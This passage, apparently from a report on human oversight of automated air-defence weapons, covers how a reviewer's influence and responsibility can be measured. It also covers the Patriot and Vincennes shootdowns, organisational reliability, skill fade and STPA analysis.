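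| Measure | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about unflagged tracks answered correctly | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong flags stopped, among those reviewed | 60% | 70% |
| Right flags passed, among those reviewed | 90% | 95% |
| Flags reviewed in time during a raid | 95% | 58% |
| Planted classifier faults reported within five minutes | 80% | 90% |

The average result is 79% and the average minimum is 77%, so a combined score with equal weights would pass this battery. The separate minimums show that the battery fails in a raid because reviewers have too little time. Two more reviewers would provide that time, but further training probably would not.

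## Measuring how much the human changes the outcome

A reviewer who knows what is in the sky, can spot wrong flags and has time to refuse them may still rarely change what the gun does, because the classifier is nearly always right. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure how much difference the person makes. Its measure, causal responsibility, is the share of a system's actions that depends on the human and cannot be predicted from the machine alone. The paper distinguishes this from role responsibility, the duties for which a person answers to others.

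### Entropy and the measure

The model uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An outcome that is certain has none, and one that happens 98% of the time has about 0.14 bits, because anyone who bets on it will nearly always win. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose one analyst knows only how often the battery fires. Another also knows everything in the machine: its sensor readings, its analysis and the action it selected. The second analyst can predict each shot better, and the measure is the share of the uncertainty that remains:

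responsibility = *H*(action, given everything in the machine) / *H*(action)

A result of 0 means the machine's state fully determines the action, so the action would be the same without the person. A result of 1 means the machine's state does not help predict the action at all. The formula counts everything the machine's state does not predict as human influence, which could include the effects of an unreliable radio link.

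### Five reviewers at the battery

A simplified version is enough for the battery. It assumes that the analyst knows only whether the classifier flagged a track, and that the battery never fires without a flag. Out of 100 tracks, the classifier flags 23, of which 19 are correct and 4 are wrong. The attentive reviewer approves 18.05 of the correct flags and 1.2 of the wrong ones, or about 84% of all flags.

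The battery never fires on an unflagged track, so no uncertainty remains there. It fires on about 84% of flagged tracks, which leaves an entropy of 0.64 bits for each. Since 23% of tracks are flagged, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.23 × 0.64, or about 0.148 bits. The battery fires on 19.25% of all tracks, so the total uncertainty is 0.707 bits. The attentive reviewer's score is therefore 0.148 / 0.707, or about 0.21.

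| Reviewer | Flags approved | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Total uncertainty (bits) | Score | Errors per 100 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 2% of flags at random | 98% | 0.033 | 0.770 | 0.04 | 5.3 |
| Attentive | 84% | 0.148 | 0.707 | 0.21 | 3.2 |
| Refuses 16% of flags at random | 84% | 0.148 | 0.707 | 0.21 | 7.4 |
| Never wrong about a flag | 83% | 0.153 | 0.701 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.230 | 0.515 | 0.45 | 12.5 |

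An error is either a harmless object engaged or a hostile one left alone. The coin-tosser has the highest score but also makes the most errors, and a reviewer who judges every flag correctly scores less than half as high. The score measures how much a reviewer influences the outcome, regardless of whether their judgement is good. In this simplified version, it also depends only on how many flags the reviewer refuses, so it has the same weakness as the override rate.

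*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates how much new information the AI adds to what the person already knows from how well the person uses that information. The battery's commander could likewise report the reviewer's errors alongside the score.

The score also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the machine. Suppose the screen shows the classifier's confidence in each flag, and the reviewer refuses the least confident 16%. An analyst who looks only at the flags would score this reviewer 0.21. An analyst who also includes the confidence figure could predict every refusal and would score the reviewer 0.

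A similar problem affects scores of how much a person contributed to a text written with AI. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) tested a score based on how predictable the person's input makes the final text. The same articles could average 85% or 15% human, depending on whether the evaluator was given the full prompt or only what the user had typed.

### The analysis of a weapon system

Douer and Meyer applied the full measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless, after which a person makes the final decision. Unlike the battery's reviewer, this person can also engage objects that the machine classified as harmless. In the main example, 20% of objects are targets, and the person and the machine each have some ability, measured by *d′*, to tell targets from harmless objects.

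If both put the same value on hits and mistakes, the person's share depends mainly on who is better at the task:

| Machine's ability compared with the person's | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, both poor | 60% to 80% |
| Equal, both good | 40% to 60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The human share of responsibility rises when the operator and the machine's designers have different priorities. If the designers cared far more about missed targets than the operator does, the machine would flag objects on much weaker evidence than the operator would accept. The operator should then rely on it less, and the human share can reach 40% to 50% even when the machine is three times as able as the operator.

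These figures describe an ideal operator, who knows exactly how good the machine is and combines its output perfectly with what they see themselves. A share near zero therefore means that the operator's best choice is almost always to follow the machine, not that they are lazy or lack authority.

### Laboratory tests

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the predictions on students, because real people are not ideal operators. Each student played a quality inspector and decided from a rectangle's height whether a product was defective. A red or green square showed a classification system's result. Douer and Meyer controlled how well the students could judge the products by changing how much the heights of good and defective ones overlapped.

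In the first experiment, 60 students each used two systems, one with good accuracy and one with poor accuracy. In the second, 30 students with poor ability used two good systems, one of which had a very different threshold and wrongly marked 65% of intact products as defective. The researchers calculated measured responsibility from what participants did after 50 practice trials with each system.

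| Participant's ability | System | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |
| Poor | Good (second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| Poor | Good, very different threshold | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the predicted and measured averages is 0.98. This overstates the model's accuracy, because two sets of numbers can rise and fall together without matching. The model ranked the conditions well, but where it predicted 12%, participants' measured responsibility was more than three times as high.

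That case matters most for advanced weapons, because it pairs a weak human with a strong machine. Participants overestimated themselves and overruled the system too often, and this extra influence made the results worse. They achieved a *d′* of 2.0 with the system, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better if they had followed its output every time.

Participants also rated their own contribution, and the average ratings followed measured responsibility closely across the six conditions (a correlation of 0.94). Averages over groups that used very different machines can match measured responsibility even if individuals judge themselves badly, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the driving experiment, in which the sense of control had little to do with behaviour. Douer and Meyer also found that the ratings depended more on how good participants thought the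 system was than on what they had contributed, so someone who misjudges the system may also misjudge their own contribution.

### The dairy and the moral crumple zone

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and indicates that a full container is empty, and flushing that container ruins the milk.

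There are about 144 true alerts a day, so 99.975% of alerts are true. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory, with 90% accuracy, whether a container was empty. Even when an operator thinks a container still has milk in it, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. Checking takes a 15-minute trip up a ladder, which costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was true. A wrong flush costs 5,040 shekels. For an operator with doubts, the expected loss is about 748 shekels from checking and 11 from flushing. The best policy is therefore to always flush, which makes the operator's calculated responsibility zero.

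Five members of staff then judged three invented incidents:

- An operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator who took part thought the worker bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings.
- An operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 400 litres. The supervisor and both managers now assigned only partial responsibility, partly because the alert had seemed more plausible.
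- An operator doubted an alert, checked, and found that it was true. Most of the staff approved of the decision, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay.

Douer and colleagues call these ratings anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how managers in general think. The supervisor reasonably said that the operator in the first incident should have consulted the shift manager, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. A full container normally lasts four hours. The calculation treats the operator's memory as equally reliable for every container and doesn't include the option of asking. Asking about 144 alerts a day to catch one false alert a month would be a poor use of time, but a display of when each container was last filled would provide the same evidence with little effort. The operator would then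 have a good reason to overrule some alerts, and so would have a share of responsibility above zero.

In the first incident, the operator is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure that they had little power to prevent. The model can quantify this as the difference between the responsibility that others assign to a person and the responsibility it calculates. For the dairy operator, that difference was close to its maximum.

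People may blame humans more readily than machines even when both contribute similarly. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), experimenters swapped the roles in a story so that an AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out, for instance by hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the human more causal and more blameworthy than the AI. The story involved a crime rather than a factory accident, but the result suggests that a low score alone would not protect an operator from blame.

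At the battery, a reviewer who stops looking and approves almost everything has a measured responsibility score near zero, but the low score alone should not excuse the reviewer. Douer and Meyer's distinction between ideal and measured responsibility helps identify where the fault may lie. If an ideal reviewer would also score near zero, the fault lies with whoever designed a job that gives the person nothing to add. If an ideal reviewer would score much higher, the person may have neglected the job, or may have lacked the time or training to do it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that a record of who contributed what is evidence for decisions about accountability but cannot settle them.

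### Single events and changing conditions

An investigator usually wants to know about one shot, but entropy cannot be calculated from a single event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two further measures. The first compares three estimates of the probability that an object is a target: one based only on the machine's output, one based only on the person's observations, and one based on both. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's, the larger the person's share of the information.

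In the worked example, the machine is better overall than the person at telling targets from harmless objects (*d′* of 2.0 against 1.5), and it reports a target. Its report alone makes a target 72% likely. The person sees strong signs of a harmless object, which alone make a target only 1% likely. Combining the two gives an estimate of 8%. The person supplies 79% of the information, despite being the weaker judge overall, because their evidence is much clearer here.

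The second measure is how reasonable the person's choice was, given what they knew. It is 1 for the action with the best expected result and lower for others. In the example, the person rejects the object, which turns out to be a target. The choice still rates 1, because rejecting had the best expected result even though it is wrong in 8% of these cases.

The rating of any action other than the best depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The formula divides the exponential of the chosen action's expected value by that of the best action. An action that is $1,000 worse than the best therefore rates 0.37 if the analyst counts in thousands of dollars, and almost zero if in dollars. Both measures also require a record of what the person saw, so the battery would have to store what the reviewer's screen showed along with the decision.

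The original model assumes that abilities stay constant, but reviewers get tired. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, modelled decisions in which the information changes over time. They found that a machine must be very accurate to have much influence, and that even then it is unlikely to sway a person who is also very accurate. If fatigue makes that person less accurate, the machine's influence can grow sharply. They call this effect a "Responsibility Cliff", and a score averaged over a twelve-hour shift could hide it.

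Other researchers have since worked on a different measure for traffic, based on how much one road user's movements reduce others' options. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) applies it to continuous movement, and *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends it to groups. The measure is better suited to situations like a car boxing in a cyclist than to those where a reviewer answers yes or no.

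### Are human-in-the-loop policies misleading?

Douer and Meyer conclude that simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile", because they do not ensure that the person plays a major role in the outcome. They are right about rules that require only a person's approval, since all five of the battery's reviewers would satisfy such a rule, including the one who decides by flipping a coin.

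Their claim that in-the-loop and on-the-loop control can give the same responsibility is weaker, because it holds only if time does not matter. On a quiet day, the attentive reviewer scores 0.21 under both the approval design and the veto design. In a raid, when the reviewer reaches only 58% of flags, the simplified score is 0.46 for approval and 0.14 for veto. The two designs clearly have different effects, but the higher score for approval is not an achievement, since much of it comes from flags that lapsed because nobody looked at them.

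They also argue that, as machines improve, the choice will be between removing the human and limiting the machines, since anything in between risks keeping people only to satisfy regulators. But their own analysis supports a third option, which is for designers to give the human independent information. They found that people who have such information have significant responsibility. For example, a reviewer with a live feed of flight plans might overrule a classifier that is far better at reading radar.

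An average also gives little weight to rare events, however severe. Suppose a reviewer approves every flag except those on aircraft with people on board. On the earlier assumptions, this reviewer would refuse about one flag in 5,750 and score about 0.0007, almost the same as someone who never looks, yet would save a crewed aircraft about once in every 69 hours of quiet-day traffic. The coin-tosser would score more than 600 times as high but would let the battery fire on half of those aircraft.

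A score for the whole period also hides faults in the machine. When the classifier starts to flag half of all harmless objects, the attentive reviewer's score rises from 0.21 to 0.67. But if the fault is present only 1% of the time, the score for the whole period is 0.22.

This is a good reason not to remove a reviewer because of a low average, but the reviewer might still fail in the rare case, since complacency could lead them to approve that flag too. A rule that relies on the reviewer for such cases should therefore require tests with simulated crewed aircraft in the queue.

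## Measuring whether an organisation can keep control

A reviewer who refuses every shot at a simulated helicopter in a test may still approve a shot at a real one. During the test, the reviewer was probably rested, all three posts were filled and no senior officer was pressing for an answer. In service, other people decide how many reviewers are on shift, how long they train, whether they are promoted for speed or for care, and what happens to someone who wrongly refuses a shot. Those decisions affect whether anyone questions the machine, but a test of the reviewer does not measure their effect.

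### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented example is Patriot, the US Army's main air defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many friendly aircraft to mistake for missiles.

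On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. American investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

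The procedures were part of the problem. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the factors that contributed, including these:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado fitted it.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, most likely a power failure.
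- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF query, which all coalition aircraft could answer.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at identifying false alarms.

The inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. It estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different events, but the difference matters because better training might have led the crew to wait if they had a minute. With less than ten seconds, they could have done little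 except follow the computer or ignore it.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker picked up a Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot.

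An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes it to hindsight bias. The officer made a mistake, but the safeguard worked only if he remembered, during an apparent attack, that "ready" meant "fire". The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That prevented a third shootdown, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, and the base would have been in danger if Iraq had launched more of them.

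### What the Army measured before and after

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine successfully engaged real ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gives a far more favourable figure. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one for every 20,500. Both figures are correct. When real threats are rare, a classifier can be right about nearly every aircraft and still be wrong about many of the targets it presents to the crew. Crews who had heard only that the classifier was nearly always right would have trusted it too much.

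Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information had not reached the crews' training or procedures. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. It judged crews by how well they performed routine drills, so crews who did well believed they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

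The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions independently. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, but found that the IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries were poorly connected to other air defences. It also thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

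The Army tested new software and a larger coordination centre in 2006, partly because it no longer considered two people in a van sufficient for these decisions. While preparing for the test, crews completed their scheduled training without reaching the required level of performance. Errors like those of 2003 recurred in the test. Hawley criticises the testers for relying on questionnaires about the operators' effect on the system, because operators new to a system may not know what they are missing. For years, staff had dismissed human performance problems as training issues to fix later, and mostly never fixed them.

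In 2017, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that the system could be wrong and adding such cases to training. But he said that training was not much longer than before and that operators moved on before they became proficient. Hawley was judging an Army that had ignored his 1992 warning about automatic mode, and his account may not describe today's units. It is still useful because it identifies figures that looked good while control was poor: training events completed, drills passed and operators satisfied.

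### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The American Navy runs Aegis, a system similar to the Army's Patriot, in a different way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two. Each has a setting in which people must fire and another in which the machine fires unless they stop it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy prefers people to decide. Several qualified sailors help to identify each track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic setting. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty.

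Under the same manual, crews must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they receive no correct reply. Similar reasoning led to the loss of the Tornado. Scepticism about equipment is of limited use if crews are required to fire when in doubt.

The Navy's approach also failed to prevent a worse disaster on 3 July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Aegis data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder signal, but crew members reported a descending military aircraft.

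The Aegis sensors worked correctly, but the displays were easy to misread. Kahn and colleagues give this too little weight when they conclude that the system worked correctly and that the crew misread it under stress. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, operators had to compare successive altitude readings during a gun battle. The airliner's track number had also changed, and the system had reassigned the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. Someone who looked up the old number may have read out the wrong aircraft's altitude. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the airliner to be no threat, so the confusion on the Vincennes was not inevitable.

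The comparison shows that two services can run similar machines very differently, but it does not show which approach is safer. Patriot crews are smaller and often have less time, and three shootdowns are too few to compare rates. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it cannot show how that crew trained.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that, as machines took over more tasks, operators were left with a role that was minimal but impossibly complex, and that armed forces gradually came to regard this as normal. In their view, to have meaningful control over a targeting decision, an operator must know how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation sufficiently,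 and be able to question the machine's choice.

The catalogue records what the systems can do, but not how crews use them. The four detailed cases are all failures, so they cannot show how often operators with similar equipment prevent failures. They do support the narrower point that a limited role for operators can become normal without anyone deciding that it should. Patriot's operators became supervisors over successive upgrades, while their training and the Army's tests were still based on the traditional operator role.

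### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than their work would lead anyone to expect. Their main cases were air traffic control, a nuclear power company and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. On a carrier, even a very junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised such high-reliability organisations in terms of five habits:

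- They treat small failures as signs of larger ones.
- They resist simple explanations.
- They pay close attention to what is happening in daily operations.
- They prepare to recover from errors as well as to prevent them.
- In an emergency, they let the person who knows most decide, whatever that person's rank.

Weick and Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the carrier USS Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine might suck it in. The crew diverted airborne aircraft to land bases until they found the tool, and held a ceremony the next day to commend the sailor. At the battery, the equivalent would be to thank a reviewer who halted all firing because the classifier looked wrong, even if it turned out to be working.

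Hawley thinks that Patriot units did not qualify as high-reliability organisations in either 2003 or 2017, but that nuclear submarines do. In 2001 the American submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship while its crew was demonstrating an emergency manoeuvre to civilian guests, and nine people died. Anyone who applies the label must decide whether such an accident disqualifies the submarine force or is a rare exception that high-reliability theory allows.

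The theory has a serious weakness because researchers chose organisations with good records and then described their habits, so they could not tell how many organisations with the same habits had failed. Sagan examined America's control of nuclear weapons, which also had an apparently excellent record, and found a series of close calls. Good evidence would come from scoring many comparable organisations on the five habits and then counting their accidents, but accidents are usually too rare for this to work.

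Friendly shootdowns by Patriot batteries were rare. About 60 batteries took part in a war of about 30 days, and there was one friendly shootdown for every 900 battery-days. At that rate, a typical battery has a 97% chance of getting through a month of war without one. Nearly every commander would have seen no friendly shootdowns by their own battery, even if its crew trusted the system without question.

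The sociologist and Army officer Scott Snook proposed that a safe organisation can become unsafe without anyone noticing through "practical drift", the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure. In his example, from 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews routinely entered the area before the fighters had checked it, contrary to the written order. They also used a different radio frequency from the fighters and the wrong transponder code for the area. Controllers in a radar aircraft, who were supposed to track both groups, did not intervene. Each group had adapted the rules to suit its own work while assuming that the others still followed them.

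Snook reconstructed a single accident, and almost any accident investigation will find some broken rules. Many departures from procedure are harmless or even improvements. But drift is easier to measure than a culture of reliability. The battery's logs show how long each reviewer has a track open and whether they look at the flight plans. If the written procedure assumes 15 seconds per review and the typical review has fallen to six over a year, the staffing calculations and accuracy tests no longer describe the real work. The commander would still have to find out whether the reviewers have become more skilled or less careful.

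### What surveys can predict

Organisational psychologists try to detect safety problems before an accident by asking staff about their work. One thing they measure is safety climate, the staff's shared view of how much priority the organisation really gives safety when it conflicts with speed or cost. They might ask whether supervisors ignore shortcuts when work is behind schedule. Dov Zohar developed the first well-known measure of safety climate in Israeli factories in 1980.

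A 2009 meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and two colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries. The correlation was only −0.14 for an individual's own perception of the climate. If both group climate and accidents follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.39 means that the group with the better climate has fewer accidents in about 63% of randomly chosen pairs. That relationship is far too weak to certify a particular unit as safe.

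Safety climate and injuries also affect each other. In 2010 Beus, Payne and two colleagues combined studies that measured climate before injuries with studies that measured it afterwards. Past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than climate predicted future injuries. Of the topics covered in the questionnaires, staff's view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries. These results mostly concern workplace injuries such as falls and cuts, which are common enough to measure, and may not apply to rare disasters. BP's Texas City refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005.

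Psychological safety is the belief that people can admit a mistake or question a decision without being punished or humiliated. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson found that teams with more of it did more to learn from errors. Psychological safety is relevant to a lieutenant who doubts a major's approval of a shot, but a link with learning in a factory does not establish that anyone in a high-scoring team will overrule a classifier when they have 40 seconds to decide.

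Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability more directly with automation in an experiment published in 2000. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance in a simulated flight task. Students who had to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those who had to justify something else, such as their speed, did not benefit in the same way. The benefit may be weaker in professionals, since imposed accountability had no significant effect on airline pilots in a related experiment.

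To find out what reviewers feel accountable for, a commander could look at what the base investigates. If a reviewer refuses to engage a hostile drone, it may explode in full view, and an inquiry will certainly follow. But when the battery shoots down a harmless drone, the wreckage may land far away and nobody may ask about it. Reviewers who see only refusals investigated will learn to approve. The base could counter this by reviewing a random sample of approvals as carefully as it reviews failures.

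### What records can show

Near-miss reports can reveal hazards before they do harm, but the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Suppose one battery has 10 close calls in a month and reports 8, while another has 30 and reports 6. Judged by the number of reports, the second battery would look safer, even though it had three times as many close calls. Edmondson found a similar problem in hospitals in the 1990s. The better-led nursing teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because their members were more willing to report them. A battery could check its reports against its logs. If the logs show 20 shots cancelled at the last moment and staff reported only four, staff are under-reporting close calls.

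Staffing is simpler to measure, but the usual figure, the percentage of positions filled, can mislead. The useful figure is the share of hours in which every review post has a qualified and rested person at the screen. Three posts staffed around the clock need about 13 people on 40-hour weeks. A base with 11 is 85% staffed, but it can fill all three posts for only 62% of the week. Its staff supply 440 hours a week, and keeping two posts filled at all times uses 336, which leaves 104 for the third. During a raid in the other 38% of the week, only two reviewers would be on duty, and many approvals would come too late.

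A force that automates because it lacks people may also lack the people to supervise the automation. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that armed forces with recruitment problems, such as those of Japan and Britain, see AI as a possible remedy. Expired qualifications are another warning sign. America's Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that 37% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had lapsed. The USS John S. McCain, whose crew lost control of its steering that summer, was one of these ships.

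| Measure | Evidence for it | How a unit could improve the figure without improving control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate survey | Moderate link with workplace injuries | Pressing staff for good answers, which is easy in a team of 13 |
| Psychological safety survey | Linked to learning in teams, little evidence on automation | The same |
| Number of near-miss reports | Helps to find hazards, but the number is ambiguous | Rewarding low numbers or setting a quota |
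| Staffing against plan | Follows from the measured workload | Counting trainees, adding overtime or lowering the plan |
| Planted errors | Measures the skill directly, if the tests resemble real cases | Warning staff or choosing easy errors |

Safety climate has the best statistical support of these measures, but planted errors measure more directly what the battery needs to know. All of them become less reliable when a commander's promotion depends on the result. An outside team could collect the figures, and the base could use surveys to look for problems rather than to rank units.

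### Skills that fade

A reviewer may pass every test on joining but lose the skill later. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that people whose only job is to approve a machine's actions eventually lose the ability to supervise it. An Army briefing on the Patriot missile system, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), offers some support. It reported that key officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had faded.

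Skills decline when people stop using them. A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and two colleagues found that performance dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, and that mental skills declined more than physical ones. But the battery's reviewer still judges tracks with a classifier's help, and might get worse only at the parts that the classifier does.

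A 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues is closer to this situation. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

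The study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The doctors' workload had also changed. Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have searched less attentively without the highlighting they had come to expect, which would probably be easier to reverse than lost skill. Either lost skill or reduced attention would be a concern at a base whose classifier might fail during a raid.

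The battery could test for fading skills by having reviewers judge simulated tracks without any flags and comparing their scores with those from their first month. Small tests would miss a gradual decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% correct, the base would need roughly 360 tracks in each of the two tests. That is a lot for one reviewer, but a team of 13 could split them into about 28 each per test. The combined result could still miss a decline in one reviewer.

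### Finding missing feedback with STPA

None of these measures shows where in an organisation a warning gets lost. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a way to look for such failures before an accident. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) explains the theory behind STPA and uses a related method to investigate the loss of the Tornado. The theory treats safety as a problem of control, in which each level of an organisation sets limits on the level below and needs feedback on whether they hold. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a model of what it controls, and accidents most often happen when that model is wrong, as when the Patriot crew took the Tornado for an incoming missile.

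An analysis of the battery would have four steps. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths aboard a friendly aircraft or a strike on the base. They then name the hazards that could lead to those losses, which here are that the battery fires on a harmless object or fails to fire on a hostile one.

Second, they draw the control structure. The reviewer controls the gun, the battery commander controls the reviewers and the mode, and headquarters controls staffing, training and software. Orders run down the diagram and feedback runs up.

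Third, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA uses four categories for this, and the table shows how they apply to two actions, assuming that the commander can switch from the approval design to the veto design.

| How an action can be unsafe | The reviewer approves a shot | The commander switches to the veto design |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen when needed | A hostile drone gets through | Flags lapse unreviewed in a raid |
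| It happens when it should not | The battery fires at a helicopter | A faulty classifier fires almost unchecked |
| It comes too early or too late | The reviewer approves before the flight plans load | Most of the raid is already over |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable to a single button press | The veto design stays on when civilian flights resume |

Fourth, they ask why each unsafe action might seem reasonable at the time. Suppose the commander switches to the veto design while the classifier is flagging half of all harmless objects. The commander's screen shows 3.5 flags a minute instead of the usual 1.4, which looks like the start of a raid. The number of tracks would show that it isn't, because it is still six a minute. The share of flags the reviewer refuses would also be evidence. About two thirds of flags are now wrong, and an attentive reviewer stops 70% of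 wrong flags, so refusals would rise from 16% of all flags to about half. Neither figure appears on the commander's screen, so the analysis leads to a requirement that the commander must see both before changing the mode.

The analysts then repeat the exercise one level up. Headquarters might install a software update without telling the base which objects the new version tends to misclassify. The contractor may know this from its tests but report it only to the office that bought the system. Headquarters might also cut a review post because its reports show shots fired and drones destroyed but not how many flags lapsed. The first gap occurred with Patriot, where the Army's tests had found the misclassifications but the crews never learned of them. For the battery, the remedy would be to send every base the list of known errors before an update goes live, and to report lapsed flags and planted-error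 results to whoever sets staffing levels.

Much of the evidence for STPA comes from comparisons of how many hazards different methods find. Leveson has described one by the Electric Power Research Institute, in which separate teams analysed a nuclear plant system with different methods. The teams had not been told about an incident that had happened there, and only the STPA team found the scenario behind it. This is encouraging, but it is one incident, and finding more hazards does not prove that an organisation will have fewer accidents. STPA gives no probabilities, so the base cannot use it to decide which gap to close first. Its results also depend on who takes part, and a team that wants a quick approval can draw feedback lines that do not exist in practice. To check that a line is real, the base could plant the classifier fault during an exercise and see whether the commander still switches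 to the veto design.

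## Civil standards for automation and human oversight

An exercise like that is optional unless a commander or a regulator requires it. In civil fields, regulators and standards bodies have written rules for automation and for the people who oversee it. How much a rule demands depends on who decides the level of human control, what must be measured, what result counts as a pass, and who checks the result.

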